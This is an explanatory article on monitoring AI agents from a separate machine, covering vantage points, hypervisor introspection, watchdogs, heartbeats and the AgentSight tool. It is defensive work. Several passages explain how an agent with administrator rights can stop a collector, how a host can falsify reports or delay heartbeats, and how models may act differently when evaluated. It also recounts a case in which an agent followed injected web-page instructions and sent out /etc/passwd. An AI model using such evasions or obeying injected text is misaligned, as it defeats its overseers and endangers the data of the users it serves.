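# Monitoring an AI system from a separate machine: what an outside monitor can and cannot see

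## What does it mean to monitor an AI system from a different machine?

An AI system often runs on one machine or group of machines, the *host*, while a system on a different machine, the *monitor*, collects evidence about the AI and judges it. The host and monitor may belong to different organisations. Separating them is useful because whoever controls a machine, whether an intruder or the AI system itself, can interfere with a monitor on that same machine. But a separate monitor has to work from the evidence that reaches it, such as messages, logs, network traffic, answers to test questions, or readings of the host's power use.

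*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-4) defines monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. *Post-deployment* monitoring is measurement after a system has gone into at least partial operation. The term covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes adoption rates and effects on the economy. A dashboard of response times and a security team's review of last week's logs both count as monitoring under this definition.

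### The parts and who owns them

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers called *weights* that are set by training. To run the model, *serving software* loads the weights onto specialised chips, takes in text and returns the model's replies. An *agent* combines the model with a program that passes text to it, carries out the actions its replies call for, and feeds the results back. The program carries out these actions through *tools*, such as a command line, a web search or a connection to a company database.

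The agent program has several names. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) calls it a "harness". NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls it "scaffolding", and defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the scaffolding that equips it with tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment the agent runs in. It treats each as a potential point of oversight.

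These parts rarely have a single owner. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developer, who builds the system, from the deployer, who runs it for users. The compute provider supplies the hardware, and tool or service providers run the outside systems the agent contacts, such as a flight-booking site. One firm can hold several of these roles. Each role determines what its holder can know. A deployer can in principle read all the inputs and outputs, while the booking site learns only about bookings.

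With a commercial coding agent, the weights and serving software usually stay with the developer, while the agent program runs on the customer's machine. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service in which Anthropic also runs the agent program, separately from the isolated environment where code executes, and the service logs every model call, tool call and result. A cloud company can also serve the model instead of the developer. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*, Anthropic's desktop app sends conversation content only to the cloud company's endpoint, though by default Anthropic still receives some operational data, such as crash reports. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a single organisation can own the whole system, including the hardware.

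### One request, followed through

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on one of its servers. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the company's security team watches from a third machine. An engineer asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a similar request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

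The agent program first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may read and write, the current directory and, last, the engineer's sentence. It sends all of this to the developer's server as one web request. Anthropic documents a similar flow for its coding agent, Claude Code, which runs locally and encrypts every prompt and model output in transit over the network. The company's network equipment can therefore log when a connection to the developer took place and how much data moved, while the text itself is readable at the two ends of the connection.

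The developer's server arranges the material into its final order, runs the model and streams back a reply. In Bolin's example, the reply contains a piece of reasoning and a tool call. The reasoning reaches the company as a short summary plus a block of encrypted content, which OpenAI's server can decrypt but the company cannot. The tool call is an instruction to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

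The agent program runs the command on the company's server, where the operating system starts a process and opens a file. The program then adds the command's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. Codex works this way so that the developer's server doesn't have to store anything between requests. Even a developer that keeps no records therefore receives the full history at every step, until the conversation grows too long. The program then replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is also encrypted.

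The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message, such as "I added a diagram". Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. For a monitor, the message and the changed file are separate pieces of evidence, and the exchange doesn't guarantee that they agree.

If the tool call instead builds the whole project, the developer's server still sends one line and gets back whatever the build printed, but on the company's server that line may start hundreds of processes. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), whose tool *AgentSight* watches agents from the operating system, argue that records kept inside an agent framework miss what the agent does at this point, since a single shell command is enough to escape them. Operating-system records include every process and file access, but an agent writing a data-analysis script produces much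 the same events as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. This distance between low-level events and what they mean is called the *semantic gap*.

Traces also expire. As of September 2025, Anthropic's *Data policies* set a standard retention period of 30 days on the company's servers for commercial customers of Claude Code, with an option of no retention. The program could also keep sessions on the customer's machine for up to 30 days. A security team that investigates a session six weeks later may find both copies deleted.

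### Where a monitor can get its evidence

A *vantage point* is the place evidence comes from. The table lists vantage points roughly from near to far. At the nearer ones, a small collector runs on the host and sends what it records to the monitor on another machine.

| Vantage point | What a monitor can learn there | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Prompts, replies, tool calls and the output they return | What a command does after it starts; anything the program fails to record |
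| The host's operating system | Processes, file access, network connections | The purpose behind them |
| The layer beneath (for example, the software that runs virtual machines) | Memory, disk and network activity of the whole virtual machine | Which files, processes and intentions the raw data correspond to |
| The network gateway | Destinations, timing and volume; text as well, if the operator decrypts traffic there | Encrypted content; everything that stays on the host |
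| The developer's servers | Full prompts and outputs, including the model's reasoning | Effects on the host that the agent program does not send back; work done with other models |
| The computing provider | Who rents which machines, and how heavily they use them | What the computation is for |
| Outside services the agent contacts | Requests to that one service | Everything sent elsewhere; often, whether the visitor is an agent |
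| Physical signals | Power draw, heat, buildings, deliveries of equipment | The content of the work |

A monitor further from the host can sometimes see more than a closer one. The developer's servers are further from the host than the gateway is, but the developer can read text that is encrypted when it passes through the gateway. A monitor with data from two places can also make checks that neither allows alone, such as whether the commands a model requested match the processes the host started.

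*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools, including AgentSight, fail at that matching when an action happens late or in a process that does not descend from the agent's own. For example, an agent might write a script today that an unrelated scheduler runs tomorrow. The record would contain every event but not the link between the script and the model's original reply.

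Outside services have a different weakness. Many offer a dedicated interface for software, which could require agents to identify themselves, but Chan and colleagues note that an agent can instead use the website as a person would. They would also look to computing providers for oversight, at least of very large deployments, which use enough resources to be noticeable.

Physical signals matter mostly at the scale of a data centre, when the monitor may be a foreign government with no access to the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images and suppliers' records among the ways to find an undeclared site. Working out what the chips inside are doing is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes classifying a chip's activity from measures such as power consumption as "likely difficult", though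 perhaps feasible, especially if inspectors get temporary access to the code to learn what known workloads look like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the narrower task of checking an operator's declared work against the electric current a chip draws, using measurements from an NVIDIA H200.

### Watching, testing and taking the host's word

Network engineers have long distinguished passive from active measurement. *Active and Passive Metrics and Methods (with Hybrid Types In-Between)* (Morton, 2016), a memo of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes internet standards, defines a *passive* method as one that relies solely on traffic that would be there anyway and does not add, change or remove any of it. An *active* method generates its own traffic to measure. A draft revision, *Active, Passive, and Hybrid Metrics and Methods* (Fioccola,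 2026), keeps both definitions.

The distinction applies well to AI. Logging connections at the gateway is passive, while sending the model a *test query*, an input whose answer the monitor wants to check, is active. An active tester knows exactly what went in, but according to Morton, active methods influence the thing they measure to some degree. On a network, they add load. The effect can be worse with a language model. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

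Morton also defines a hybrid class for methods that add markings to existing traffic. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which are labels attached to an agent's requests so that the recipient knows what sent them. These identifiers would arguably belong in the hybrid class.

Reports supplied by the host do not fit this scheme, because the system being monitored does the measuring. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how Claude Code can export metrics and events, and optionally traces of individual requests, through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for this kind of data. The company in the running example could send all of it to the security team's machine. These reports are detailed and easy to collect, and they may be accurate, but they start only when someone changes a setting on the host, and whoever controls the host can change it back.

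How much that matters depends on whether the host is *cooperative*. On a cooperative host, the operator (the organisation that runs the AI system and controls the machine) installs collectors and hands over logs. On an uncooperative host, the operator refuses, or an intruder or the AI system itself controls enough of the machine to falsify the data it sends out. Zheng and colleagues present AgentSight as a way to avoid assuming a cooperative agent, since it observes at boundaries the agent has to cross. It still requires a cooperative operator, because someone with administrator rights must load it into the operating system.

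In a middle case, the host cooperates but the monitor does not trust it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls the two sides Prover and Verifier. The Prover runs a computing cluster and wants to show that no undeclared work took place on it. The Verifier accepts only evidence that the Prover could not have tampered with. At the far end, people download a model and run it on their own hardware, perhaps to avoid oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest having outside services refuse unidentified agents, which works only for agents that need those services.

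### How established is any of this?

Rao and colleagues give the broadest survey of the practice so far. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 people from US federal agencies, one with 26 invited outside experts, and one with 157 participants, including computing providers, deployers, academics and third-party evaluators. These attendance figures, from the methods appendix, add up to 216, though the same appendix gives the total as "over 250 participants". The team also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87, and two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and the literature by theme.

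The result is six categories of monitoring, each tied to a question:

- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- **Security:** is it secure against attack and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
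- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

The categories sort monitoring by purpose, not by where the monitor is located. A security team could investigate the fourth question from any location in the table above and get a different answer from each.

The main finding is that people across the field agree on the need for post-deployment monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still "nascent". Participants complained that they lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. Because the study collected opinions, it shows what practitioners find hard but not how often monitoring fails. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, two months before AgentSight appeared, so it misses newer tools. However, AgentSight is a prototype with three case studies and would hardly count as a validated method.

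Two of the reported problems apply directly to a monitor on a separate machine. The first is fragmented logging. When a system's components run on many machines, their records are difficult to collect and combine. The second is partial visibility. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Srikumar and colleagues that developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information needed for monitoring.

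## Why put the monitor on a separate machine, and what does the distance cost?

A monitor on the host already sees only part of what happens there, and moving it to a separate machine reduces its view further. Security teams accept this because a monitor on the host is only as trustworthy as the host itself. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's 2003 paper, *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, describes this trade-off for intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of a break-in on a computer.

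An intruder can defeat a detector by *evasion*, disguising the activity so that the detector doesn't recognise it, or by *attack*, tampering with the detector or something it relies on. Installing the detector on the host makes evasion harder because the detector can observe more of the host, but it also puts the detector within the intruder's reach. Someone who gains administrator rights can switch it off, or leave it running and feed it false information. Moving the detector into the kernel, the core of the operating system, helps only somewhat. Linux let administrators load new code into the kernel and write to its memory directly, and disabling those features stopped some ordinary programs from working.

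A detector on the network keeps working after an intruder breaks into the host, but it observes only the traffic to and from that host. It cannot observe the disk, memory or processor, and an intruder can craft traffic whose effect on the host is hard to work out.

An AI coding agent with administrator rights could stop the security team's collector with a single command, without anyone breaking in. It could even do so by accident. If an engineer asked it to free up memory on a slow server, for example, it might take the collector for an unneeded program and shut it down. The monitor on the other machine would still have everything the collector had sent before then.

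### Watching from the layer beneath

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed a position between the two. Many servers are *virtual machines*, software imitations of a complete computer. Several can share one physical machine, and the software that runs them is called a *hypervisor*. Garfinkel and Rosenblum placed their detector outside the virtual machine but on the same hardware, and had it examine the virtual machine through the hypervisor. They called this *virtual machine introspection*. The host here is the virtual machine, and only software separates it from the monitor.

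The method depends on three properties of a hypervisor. Programs inside the virtual machine can't reach the detector (isolation). The hypervisor can read all of the virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices (inspection). It can also step in when the virtual machine attempts certain operations, such as changing a protected register (interposition).

Suppose the detector has to check whether someone has tampered with the running copy of `sshd`, the program that handles remote logins. In Livewire, the prototype that Garfinkel and Rosenblum built, the check goes roughly like this:

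1. The hypervisor gives the detector access to the virtual machine's memory, as one long run of raw bytes.
2. A translation library finds `sshd` in those bytes. It has a map of the kernel's data structures, which it gets from the kernel's debugging information, and uses the map to find the list of processes and then the memory that holds `sshd`'s code.
3. A short program, the policy module, computes a hash of that code and compares it with the hash of a good copy.
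4. If the two differ, the module reports a break-in. It can also suspend the virtual machine.

The second step is needed because of the semantic gap. A hypervisor handles memory pages and disk blocks, but the monitor has to answer a question about a program. Some jobs avoid the gap, such as recording everything that enters the virtual machine, but others have to bridge it. Checking whether someone has altered a file, for example, requires knowing how the operating system lays out files on the disk.

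The map also describes the kernel as its programmers wrote it, but an intruder can change the kernel. Garfinkel and Rosenblum give the example of the system call table, which the kernel uses to find the code for each request a program makes. Detectors check this table for tampering, so attackers left it alone, made a second table and redirected the kernel to that one. The detectors kept checking the unused original. Livewire blocks this trick by locking some of the memory involved, but its designers acknowledge that many other sensitive structures remained unprotected.

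One Livewire module, the "lie detector", compares two lists of the processes running in a virtual machine. It gets one in the ordinary way, by running the `ps` command over a remote connection, and reads the other directly from kernel memory. A mismatch means that something in the virtual machine is hiding processes, and the module can detect this without identifying which part the intruder changed.

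In trials against publicly available attack tools, the lie detector worked well on rootkits, which conceal an intruder's presence, because all the rootkits in the trials hid processes. Another module stopped every kernel backdoor from installing itself. A third searched the whole memory for known malicious code and sometimes found it while it was still downloading, but its first search terms were too general and set off false alarms. These results are weaker evidence of how well Livewire would work against an opponent who knows it is there and studies how it works.

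Such an opponent could also attack the hypervisor itself. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argue that the hypervisor can be trusted because it is small and simple. They cite two research hypervisors of around 30,000 lines of code each, far fewer than in an operating system. They also call a compromise of the hypervisor a "catastrophic failure" for their design, because everything else depends on it.

For an AI agent, the translation solves only part of the problem. The library is possible because kernel structures follow definitions that a programmer can look up, but an agent's purposes have no such definitions. AgentSight, which the next section covers, is an attempt to solve this harder part of the problem.

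### A fault that stops the AI should not stop the monitor

Ordinary faults, as well as intruders, are a reason to separate the monitor from the host. If the two share a power supply or a network switch, one fault can disable both, and nobody gets an alarm.

Engineers who build control systems have long used *watchdogs*, devices that reset or shut down a computer unless it keeps signalling that it is running. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, the earliest designs used a dedicated chip next to the processor, while newer ones may be inside the microcontroller or in the chip that manages its power. A watchdog inside the microcontroller can share a clock or power supply with the processor it watches, which weakens the protection.

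Cars offer the most developed example. In a modern car, no cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the engine. A controller reads the pedal and decides how much power to deliver, so a faulty controller could make the car accelerate by itself. A working group of the German car industry standardised a monitoring scheme for this, known as E-Gas, which Texas Instruments (2022) summarises in a safety manual for its microcontrollers. It has three levels:

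- **Level 1** does the actual job, such as computing the engine's power.
- **Level 2** checks level 1's work using a selected set of values.
- **Level 3** is an additional, external element that checks whether the first two levels are running correctly.

Levels 1 and 2 can run on the same chip. If that chip starts to miscalculate, the check may go wrong along with the job, so level 3 has to run on a different chip. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, a blog post by the engineer nvdungx that paraphrases the specification, explains that level 3 tests the main controller by question and answer and can trigger a safety reaction without the controller's help.

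The question-and-answer method improves on a simpler watchdog that measures only the interval between pulses from the controller. A controller might keep sending pulses on time while calculating incorrectly. The patent document *Control device, monitoring system and method of checking success or failure* describes the question-and-answer method, in which the monitoring chip sends random data with an instruction for a calculation and the controller returns the result.

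Texas Instruments' *Q&A Watchdog Timer Configuration for DRV3205-Q1* (2016) works through the details for a chip that drives electric motors in cars and watches the microcontroller that commands it. One round has four steps:

1. The controller requests a question, and the chip returns one of 16 possible numbers.
2. The controller does a fixed series of calculations on the number, which produce four answers. For question 8 they are D2, 22, DD and 2D, in the hexadecimal notation that programmers use.
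3. The controller sends the first three answers within a first time window and the fourth within a second.
4. The chip checks the values, the order and the timing. If everything is right, it lowers a failure counter and moves to a new question. If anything is wrong, it raises the counter and keeps the same question.

When the counter reaches a preset limit, the chip can cut the power to the motor. Answering too early also counts as a failure, because it may mean the program skipped part of its work.

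The longest time to detect a fault is the limit multiplied by the combined length of the two windows. With windows of 5.5 milliseconds each and a limit of 5, that is 5 × 11 = 55 milliseconds. A lower limit shortens this time but allows fewer glitches before the monitor reports a fault. The monitor would also miss a controller that fails every second round, because each good round cancels a bad one and the count never reaches 5.

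A monitor should be able to act as independently as it judges. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) describes a system in which a wrong, early or late answer from the controller makes the watchdog open a separate emergency switch, so the faulty controller doesn't have to carry out its own shutdown. A security team that can stop an agent only by sending a "stop" message to the agent program has no such switch. Cutting the host's network connection or suspending its virtual machine comes closer.

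#### What a correct answer proves

The four answers show that the controller can keep time and, if it calculates them, that it can do the arithmetic. But the 2016 guide allows the controller to look the answers up in a stored table, which takes only 64 bytes for 16 questions with four one-byte answers each. Correct answers then show only that the controller can read its memory on schedule. In a support note on a related chip, Texas Instruments recommends calculating the answers because that tests more of the processor.

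A controller can answer every question correctly and still make bad decisions. If a broken sensor signals that the driver has floored the pedal, for example, the controller can speed the car up while still answering perfectly. *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020) makes the same point about deliberate attacks. A monitor of the controller typically misses an attack on the sensor data, and vice versa, so the paper recommends monitors at both levels.

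The same limit applies to an AI system. A server can pass every health check, and its model can answer test queries sensibly, while the agent running on it follows instructions an attacker hid in a web page and copies out the customer database. Catching that takes something like level 2, a check on the agent's actual work.

Two smaller practices from this field also apply to monitoring AI agents. The first is locking the monitor's settings. The motor chip's watchdog is off after a reset until the controller's own software turns it on, but its settings lock once normal operation begins. A coding agent's telemetry settings usually have no such lock, so whoever controls the host can change them. The second practice is testing the monitor. According to nvdungx, E-Gas calls for a test of the shutoff paths in every driving cycle. In some designs, the controller occasionally gives a wrong answer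 on purpose to test whether the monitoring circuit detects it. A security team could likewise have a test agent do something harmless but forbidden every day and confirm that the alarm goes off.

### When the host goes silent

A monitor on another machine has to detect whether the host is still running. Usually the host sends it a *heartbeat*, a short message at regular intervals. In a variant, the monitor sends a request and the host replies. *Deploying Health Monitoring ECU Towards Enhancing the Performance of In-Vehicle Network* (2012) proposes a unit that polls each of a car's controllers in turn and counts them as working properly as long as their replies arrive on time.

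That inference goes beyond the evidence, because a reply proves only that the controller received a message and answered it. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) uses heartbeats to catch a component that has gone silent and a separate question-and-answer protocol to cover faults in memory and processors.

A missing heartbeat is even harder to interpret, because the monitor can't distinguish between the possible causes. The host may have crashed. It may be so busy that the heartbeat is late, which could easily happen when a coding agent starts a build with hundreds of processes. Someone may have cut a cable, or a switch may have failed, while the agent keeps working. Or the host may be running normally and withholding its reports.

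A second vantage point can often narrow down the cause. If the developer's servers are still receiving requests from the agent, the host hasn't crashed. If the network gateway has lost contact with every machine in the same rack, a failed switch is the likely cause. It is much harder to tell an accidental fault in the reporting software from a deliberate one. A later section covers false and missing records.

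#### Two properties that pull against each other

Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg gave the standard theory of this problem in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). They judge a failure detector by two properties. *Completeness* means the detector eventually suspects every crashed machine and keeps suspecting it. *Accuracy* limits false suspicion, and its strongest form requires that the detector never suspect a machine before that machine crashes.

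A failure detector can easily be complete, by always reporting every machine as crashed, or accurate, by never reporting a crash. Achieving both is hard when messages can take arbitrarily long, because no waiting time is then long enough to distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the trade-off works in practice. A host sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses 1 in 100 of them at random. The monitor raises an alarm after a certain number of missed heartbeats in a row. Two in a row go missing with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and three with a probability of 1 in a million. Leaving aside the travel time of messages, this gives:

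| Missed heartbeats before an alarm | Longest time to detect a crash | False alarms from one healthy host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | About 86 a day |
| 2 | 20 seconds | About 6 a week |
| 3 | 30 seconds | About 3 a year |

At three false alarms a year per host, a company with 1,000 such hosts would get about nine a day. Sending heartbeats every second and still waiting for three misses would cut the detection time to 3 seconds, but it would also produce ten times as many false alarms, about one every 12 days for each host.

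Real losses are also less random than this, because a congested network or an overloaded machine tends to delay several heartbeats in a row. The true number of false alarms at the third setting would probably be higher.

Chandra and Toueg also consider a weaker kind of accuracy, in which the detector may make mistakes at first but eventually stops. The detector can achieve this by lengthening its waiting time after each false alarm until it exceeds the real delays. This is sensible when the host is cooperative, but whoever controls an uncooperative host can exploit it by sending heartbeats a little later each week, which makes the monitor wait longer before it reacts. The theory assumes that machines fail by stopping, so it doesn't cover a host that sends heartbeats on time but nothing else.

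#### What to do about silence

Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor can't determine what is going on. A system *fails open* if work continues without monitoring, and *fails closed* if work stops. Garfinkel and Rosenblum observed that network detectors generally fail open when they crash or receive too much traffic. Failing closed would cut off every machine that shares the connection, which would do a lot of damage. Livewire could fail closed with less damage, because the hypervisor can pause only the monitored virtual machine until the detector restarts.

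A monitor at a distance can get part of this effect with permissions that expire. Suppose the agent's access to the customer database lasts 60 seconds and the monitor renews it after each good heartbeat. If the link breaks, the access ends within a minute. The agent can still do whatever doesn't need that permission, such as deleting files on its own machine. Every false alarm also interrupts real work, which is a reason to use longer timeouts.

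E-Gas, as nvdungx describes it, compromises by treating a fault first as an "assumed defect" and only later as a "confirmed defect", with a suitable reaction for each. It allows an engine stop only when no other reaction can keep the car controllable. Similarly, a monitor might block an agent's payments and deletions after one missed heartbeat and suspend the agent's machine after three.

### Before the action, during the session or afterwards

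How much a monitor can prevent depends on when it reviews the evidence. Suppose an agent is about to upload a file of customer records to an outside website.

A monitor that reviews each action before it happens can stop the file from leaving. Livewire reviews changes to the kernel's memory this way. The hypervisor marks sensitive areas as read-only, and when a program tries to write to them, the virtual machine stops until the detector replies. Older tools checked the same areas at intervals, so they could find a change but not prevent it.

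An agent that waits for the monitor to judge each action takes longer to finish its work. In a session of 200 actions, if each automated judgement takes 2 seconds and messages take 0.05 seconds to travel to the monitor and back, the agent waits for almost 7 minutes. If a person took 3 minutes to approve each action, the session would take 10 hours longer. In this example, nearly all of the delay comes from the judgement rather than the distance between the machines.

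A monitor can limit the delay it causes by pausing only a few kinds of action. Garfinkel and Rosenblum interrupted the virtual machine only for events that clearly meant misuse, and measured no slowdown when none occurred. They expected a large slowdown from stopping at every request to the operating system. For an AI agent, the obvious actions to pause are payments, deletions and uploads. These can be hard to recognise, because an ordinary-looking command to build a project can run a script that uploads a file.

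A hypervisor can also clone a virtual machine and test a suspicious action on the clone first. This suits work that can wait, such as opening an email attachment, but not a payment, since the clone would have to either send the money or simulate the transfer.

Review *during* the session lets the agent keep working while the monitor reads its records after a short delay, so the agent loses no time unless there is an alarm. If the monitor is 30 seconds behind, a small file will already have been sent, but the monitor can still stop a long transfer partway or suspend the agent before it sends a second file.

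Periodic checks can miss short-lived processes, however. If a monitor lists the running processes every 30 seconds, a process that lives for 2 seconds has only a 1 in 15 chance of appearing on the list. Checking more often catches more of these processes but takes up more of the host's time. When Garfinkel and Rosenblum shortened the interval in their tests, the effect on a file-copying job became increasingly erratic. A collector that records every process as it starts catches the short-lived ones too, but it produces many more records to send and read.

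Review *afterwards* is too late to save the file, but the company can still limit further harm by warning its customers, changing passwords and withdrawing the agent's access. The reviewer also has the complete session, which matters when each step looks harmless by itself.

A late review can use only what was recorded, and people rarely know in advance what they will need. A hypervisor can save the complete state of a virtual machine and then record everything that enters it from outside, with the exact moment of each event. Most of what a computer does follows from its starting state and its inputs, so restoring that state and replaying the inputs reproduces the session, including details that nobody thought to log. The original idea assumed a single processor, and faithful replay is much harder on a server with many processors and AI chips working at once.

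### Hosts that are often offline

Some hosts, such as vehicles, machines at remote sites and laptops on planes, spend hours or days without a connection. An agent whose model runs on the developer's servers can't do much offline, so losing contact with the monitor is mostly a problem for open-weight models that run on the host itself, and for hosts that can reach the developer but not the monitor.

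When a host goes offline, the collector usually stores records locally and uploads them once the connection returns. Even a fast monitor can then review the agent's actions only after the fact. An upload on Thursday may show that the agent deleted the wrong files on Monday. Preventing such a mistake requires a control on the host itself, such as a rule that delays deletions until the machine is back online. But whoever controls the host can tamper with that rule, so there is still a trade-off between acting in time and being protected from tampering.

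Storage can run out too. If the collector writes 50 megabytes an hour and can keep 1,000, it is full after 20 hours. If an agent is due to run offline for three days, the collector can overwrite the first 52 hours of records, discard the last 52, or stop the agent when the space runs out, which is another way of failing closed. Numbering the records lets the monitor notice that some are missing, unless someone has renumbered them.

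The host's clock may also be wrong. An error of five minutes can make a file transfer appear to come before the command that started it. When the host reconnects, the monitor can compare its clock with the host's and correct for the difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether the error built up gradually or came from a sudden jump while the host was disconnected.

Heartbeats are of little use for such machines, because silence is normal. A company can instead withdraw a laptop's access to company systems if no records arrive for, say, seven days. A collector that breaks on the first day may then go unnoticed for most of a week. Withdrawing access also doesn't stop an open-weight model on the laptop, which can keep running without access to anything else.

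## What can be observed at the edges of the host machine?

To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program has to make a request to the kernel, called a *system call*. An AI agent's program makes these calls too, and unless the model runs on the host, the program also has to exchange messages with the model over the network. A monitor that records both the system calls and the messages can follow an agent without changing the agent's program. It can usually keep doing so when the company updates the program or switches to another one.

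The more common approach is to collect records that the agent program writes about itself. These are easier to read, but they contain only what the program's authors chose to report.

### Records the agent program writes itself

OpenTelemetry, the standard Claude Code uses to export its data, has conventions for generative AI that fix the names of fields, so a monitor can read records from different agents in the same way. The basic unit is a *span*, which records when an operation started and ended, whether it succeeded, and which earlier operation led to it. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow, and executing a tool.

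For the engineer's README request, the security team might receive one span for the whole job, with a span beneath it for each model call and each command. According to the monitoring company OpenObserve, a model call's span records by default the type of operation, the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, and the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in each direction. It omits the prompt and the reply unless someone chooses to record them, because they often contain personal data. Descriptions of the agent's tools are also optional, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. With the default settings, the team would learn how often the agent called the model and how much text passed between them, but not what the engineer asked for.

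Even with full text turned on, a span can contain only what the recording software knows. For example, OpenTelemetry warns that the provider's name is the software's best knowledge and may differ from the actual provider. The larger gap is in the tool spans. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches this kind of recording to nine agent frameworks and captures model calls, tool calls, errors and delays. It observes at points the framework exposes, so it misses what a command does after it starts.

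The conventions are also unfinished. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had "Development" status and no official release as of August. In May, Greptime (2026) found no public date for a stable version. Field names may therefore still change, and a monitor that searches for an old name after an update will find nothing, which can look as if nothing happened.

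### How AgentSight links messages to actions

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues released in August 2025, collects the messages and the system calls together. It relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and will use memory safely. AgentSight then works in four steps:

1. **Capturing the messages.** Agent programs typically encrypt their messages by calling functions in a library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that receive text for encryption and return text after decryption, and copies the text there. It therefore doesn't need the encryption keys. Since replies arrive in fragments while the model is still writing, AgentSight also has to put them back together.
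2. **Capturing the system events.** Another eBPF program records new processes and selected system calls, such as those that open files, make network connections or start programs. A filter in the kernel discards events from any process other than the agent's own and its descendants.
3. **Linking the two.** AgentSight uses three clues. One is ancestry, meaning that the process descends from the agent. Another is timing, meaning that the event follows a model's reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The last is matching arguments, meaning that a filename, web address or command in the reply turns up again in a system call.
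4. **Reading the result.** AgentSight puts the linked events into a prompt for another language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

Suppose the model's reply contains `cat README.md`, and 200 milliseconds later a descendant of the agent's process opens `README.md`. The file name, the timing and the process's ancestry all connect the event to the reply. If the reply instead starts a build that opens 400 files over the next two minutes, only ancestry connects most of those events to the reply. If an unrelated scheduler runs the script the next day, the filter discards the script's events before they can be matched to the reply. AgentLoupe found that such tools fail in this kind of case.

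Message capture also fails if an agent program includes its own encryption code instead of using a common library. Until someone writes a probe for that code, the monitor receives the system events without the conversation that would explain them.

The last step runs in the background, so the agent doesn't wait for a verdict, which may come too late to stop an upload.

#### The tests

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code by running each of three tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

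| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 seconds | 132.33 seconds | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 seconds | 23.64 seconds | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 seconds | 92.72 seconds | 0.4% |

The AgentSight paper tests the tool's usefulness in three case studies. In one, an agent had to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them, read `/etc/passwd` (a list of the machine's user accounts) and sent it to an outside server as though this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The analyst model gave the trace a high attack score and explained that the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

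In another case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight detected the unusual use of resources, and the analyst model traced it to the repeated error. In the last case, six coding agents working on one repository produced 3,153 events, even after merging. The trace showed agents waiting for one another and retrying because another agent had locked a file they needed.

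These cases show that the method can work, but a single attack example is too little to estimate a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the analyst model would mistake a harmless build for an attack. For a company with 1,000 agent sessions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean one wasted investigation a day, while 10% would mean a hundred.

#### Outside the program but still on the host

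Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they watch "tamper-proof". That is reasonable for an agent with ordinary user rights, which can't avoid the kernel or remove a probe from it. But an agent with administrator rights can remove the probe, just as it can remove any other collector on the host.

Moving AgentSight to another machine solves only part of this problem, because the collector has to stay on the host, where the system calls happen and the messages exist as readable text. The linking and the analyst model could run elsewhere.

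### What system records catch that the agent's own log misses

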